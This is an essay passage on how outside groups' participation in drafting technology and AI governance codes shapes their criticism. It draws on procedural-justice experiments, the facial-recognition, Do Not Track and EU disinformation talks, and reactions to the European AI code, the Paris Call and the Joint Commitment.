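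### Being heard and being ignored

Psychologists have studied why people like having a say even when it achieves nothing. In an experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), students worked towards a target that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

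This agrees with the Vietnamese experiment, in which being consulted affected even firms that had nothing useful to suggest. It also suggests that a convenor could cynically settle the text first and consult afterwards.

An earlier experiment by Robert Folger (1977) suggests how that strategy might backfire. Participants received an unfairly small share of the pay for their work, and some could say what they thought a fair division would be. If their pay still didn't improve, those who had spoken up could feel worse treated than those who had never had the chance. In a follow-up two years later, Folger and colleagues found that learning somebody else also thought the division unfair affected how participants reacted.

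Campaigners resemble Folger's participants more than Lind's students. They ask for particular changes and can see in the next draft whether they got them. They also talk to one another, so each soon learns that others feel ignored too. Publishing successive drafts helps researchers trace influence, but it also makes it obvious when a convenor has ignored someone.

Explaining why suggestions were rejected would probably reduce criticism. The chairs of the European code did this in detail for the second draft and then stopped, and the third draft drew the fiercest protests. But the third draft also made the largest concessions to developers, so the missing explanations may have contributed little to the protests.

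### Three internet codes that lost their critics

Negotiations over earlier technology codes show what campaigners do when they have a seat but don't get what they came for.

In 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, began talks on a voluntary privacy code for facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups left together in June 2015, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Common Sense Media, the charity that later bargained with OpenAI. The groups had asked companies to accept, at a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without businesses they had never heard of identifying them by name, but no company in the talks would agree.

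The groups had attended for more than a year, so they weren't objecting to being excluded. Illinois and Texas already required companies to get consent before collecting data on people's faces, which gave the groups a better alternative to a voluntary code. A code without a consent requirement would have been weaker than those laws, and the groups' presence might have helped persuade other states to accept it. The remaining participants finished a code in 2016 that did not require consent. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law.

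Both sides walked out of the talks on Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow a user around the internet. From 2011 a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, tried to settle what a website should do when it received the request. Browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree on what "tracking" meant. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, resigned in July 2013, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main industry body, left two months later. The consortium closed the group in 2019, by which time few websites honoured the setting.

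The disagreement about tracking existed before the critics joined the process. Advertisers made money from tracking, and privacy advocates wanted to stop it. But the process needed broad agreement, which gave each side a reason to keep arguing. Delay hurt advertisers much less than advocates because advertisers could keep tracking people in the meantime.

Platforms and advertisers wrote the European Union's 2018 code on disinformation, while a separate Sounding Board of media organisations, civil-society groups, fact-checkers and academics advised them. When the code was ready, the board published a unanimous opinion that the code contained "no clear and meaningful commitments" and no measurable objectives. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed it a few weeks later.

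The Sounding Board's criticism of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation turned out to be largely right. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it also found that the lack of common indicators made it hard to judge what the platforms had done. A much more detailed code followed in 2022, and several civil-society groups signed it. If the Sounding Board had endorsed the first version, the Commission might have taken longer to see its faults.

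### What critics said about the AI texts

The best-known walk-out in AI was the resignation of Access Now, a digital-rights group, from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind had set up the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice with academics and civil society. Access Now said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had seen no sign of the partnership changing its member companies' attitudes. Four years earlier, the group had protested at being shut out of the EU's talks on hate speech, so it evidently wanted influence and did not consider a seat enough.

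#### The European code

The European code had the widest participation of any AI text, and it drew complaints from nearly everyone. Reporters Without Borders walked out after raising concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and false information from chatbots. *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (European Writers' Council, April 2025) called the procedures flawed and too favourable to the AI industry. In a private complaint to the responsible commissioner, seen by Corporate Europe Observatory, the council described a "rushed procedure". The council's secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, asked for a list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

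The council's members also wanted developers to disclose each copyrighted work they had used for training, because otherwise an author can't tell whether a company has respected an opt-out. No list of names could have met this demand, and developers were never likely to disclose the works voluntarily.

The nearest thing to a legal dispute over the drafting was a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the Commission should not have hired consultancies with a commercial interest in AI to support the drafting (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman had already warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market. The Commission denied the groups' separate claim that technology companies got more access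 than others.

#### Paris and Washington

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc points out that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, so each developer can still decide what is too dangerous. Four civil-society groups signed the Call, but CeSIA did not. Signing may have made those four more reluctant to criticise the text in public, or they may have signed because they already liked it better than CeSIA did. The public record can't rule out the second explanation, which would be another selection effect.

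Reactions to the Joint Commitment were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Londono called the framework a positive step in many ways. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent hacking incidents. NPR reported that others found the wording vague. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signatory, said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

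Some critics wrote open letters that didn't respond to any one text. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four such letters, published between July and October 2026, which all treat independent oversight of AI as essential. The largest came from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government to help gain time to deal with emerging risks. Another, from 84 academics, technical experts and civil-society groups mostly outside rich countries, focused on human rights. The other two set out principles for independent testing.

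Few people signed more than one of the letters, which Pielemeier sees as a sign of a serious lack of coordination. This also makes it harder for a convenor to reach an agreement with "civil society", because no organisation can speak for all these critics. A deal that satisfied independent testers might do nothing for the groups worried about human rights.

### Complaints that a seat could have prevented

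Critics object to how a convenor ran the drafting, the content of the text, or the lack of any way to enforce it. The judgements in the last column are estimates because nobody can rerun the negotiations with different people.

| Complaint | Text | Subject | Could outside participation have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines and no list of participants | European code | Process | No, because those complaining already took part; better organisation could have |
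| Consultants with ties to developers | European code | Process | Unlikely, because the Commission hired them |
| No disclosure of individual works in training data | European code | Content | Only if developers had given way |
| No shared limits on risk | Paris Call | Content | Only if developers had given way |
| Vague wording | Joint Commitment | Content | Quite possibly |
| Reliance on self-policing, with no legal liability | Joint Commitment | Enforcement | Partly, since drafters could add outside checks but not liability |

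Vague wording is the most promising place for outsiders to contribute. Drafters are sometimes vague by accident, and a careful outsider can ask what a word means before everyone signs. But sometimes parties can agree only because the wording is vague, as may have happened at Dumfries House. A campaigner who insisted on precision there might have exposed a disagreement and left the parties with no agreed text.

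Outside participation in drafting can do little about the lack of legal liability. People who think AI needs binding law will consider even an excellent voluntary commitment insufficient, and may fear that it will delay legislation. Pascal's objection would have applied to the Joint Commitment no matter who wrote it.

(Grievance) predicts complaints about process. These cluster around the European code, the text with the most participants, although in theory they should be the easiest complaints to prevent. The commentators whom the Associated Press quoted on the Joint Commitment said nothing about who wrote it. A likely reason is that outsiders have more to complain about when there is a process for them to take part in. The White House never invited comments, so nobody could miss a deadline for them or find out that a rival got a longer meeting.

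A convenor who partly opens the drafting to outsiders may hear more complaints, at least for a while, than one who excludes them, but that doesn't make exclusion fairer. The Commission could have easily addressed several of the European complaints by circulating a list of organisations and giving people longer to read each draft.

### Whether a quiet launch is worth having

Much of this criticism is useful to the public, even though it is a burden for the convenor. When the oil company Amerada Hess challenged the EPA's rule on cleaner petrol, it pointed out that two sets of limits contradicted each other. All the negotiators had missed the mistake, and the EPA admitted and corrected it. An agreement never to challenge the rule would have left the error in place.

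Taking part in drafting could reduce such criticism in several ways. Groups may hold back so that they are invited again, or because they promised to keep the talks confidential. Small organisations may also have too little time left to investigate whether developers keep their commitments. Environmental groups told Kerwin and Langbein that a single negotiation took about half of their available resources, compared with 26% for participants on average, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

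A participant in the European drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that if civil-society groups stayed, the Commission could use their presence to "rubber stamp" the result, but if they left, the minimum protections might get weaker. The privacy groups in the facial recognition talks could leave more easily because two states already had laws they preferred. Campaigners on frontier AI now also have some state laws to fall back on, but those laws don't cover everything that a good commitment might.

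The evidence that participation silences people is rather weak. The asbestos association sued over a rule after signing a statement of consensus, and the European Writers' Council attacked a process while taking part in it. Kerwin and Langbein found that 95% of their interviewees named something they disliked about negotiated rulemaking, though it is easier to criticize a process to a researcher than in the press. Groups that need a developer's money or goodwill may behave differently, and those that keep quiet for that reason are unlikely to disclose it.

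Convenors can reduce the risk by not requiring unanimous support. In the EPA negotiations, 36% of participants understood consensus to mean something looser than unanimity, such as a result that everyone could live with. Freeman and Langbein point out that a loose rule lets a representative dissent on one issue without abandoning the whole agreement. An AI convenor could also publish the dissents alongside the text. Campaigners could then keep taking part without appearing to approve of the whole text, and readers would know from the start which disputed clauses to watch.
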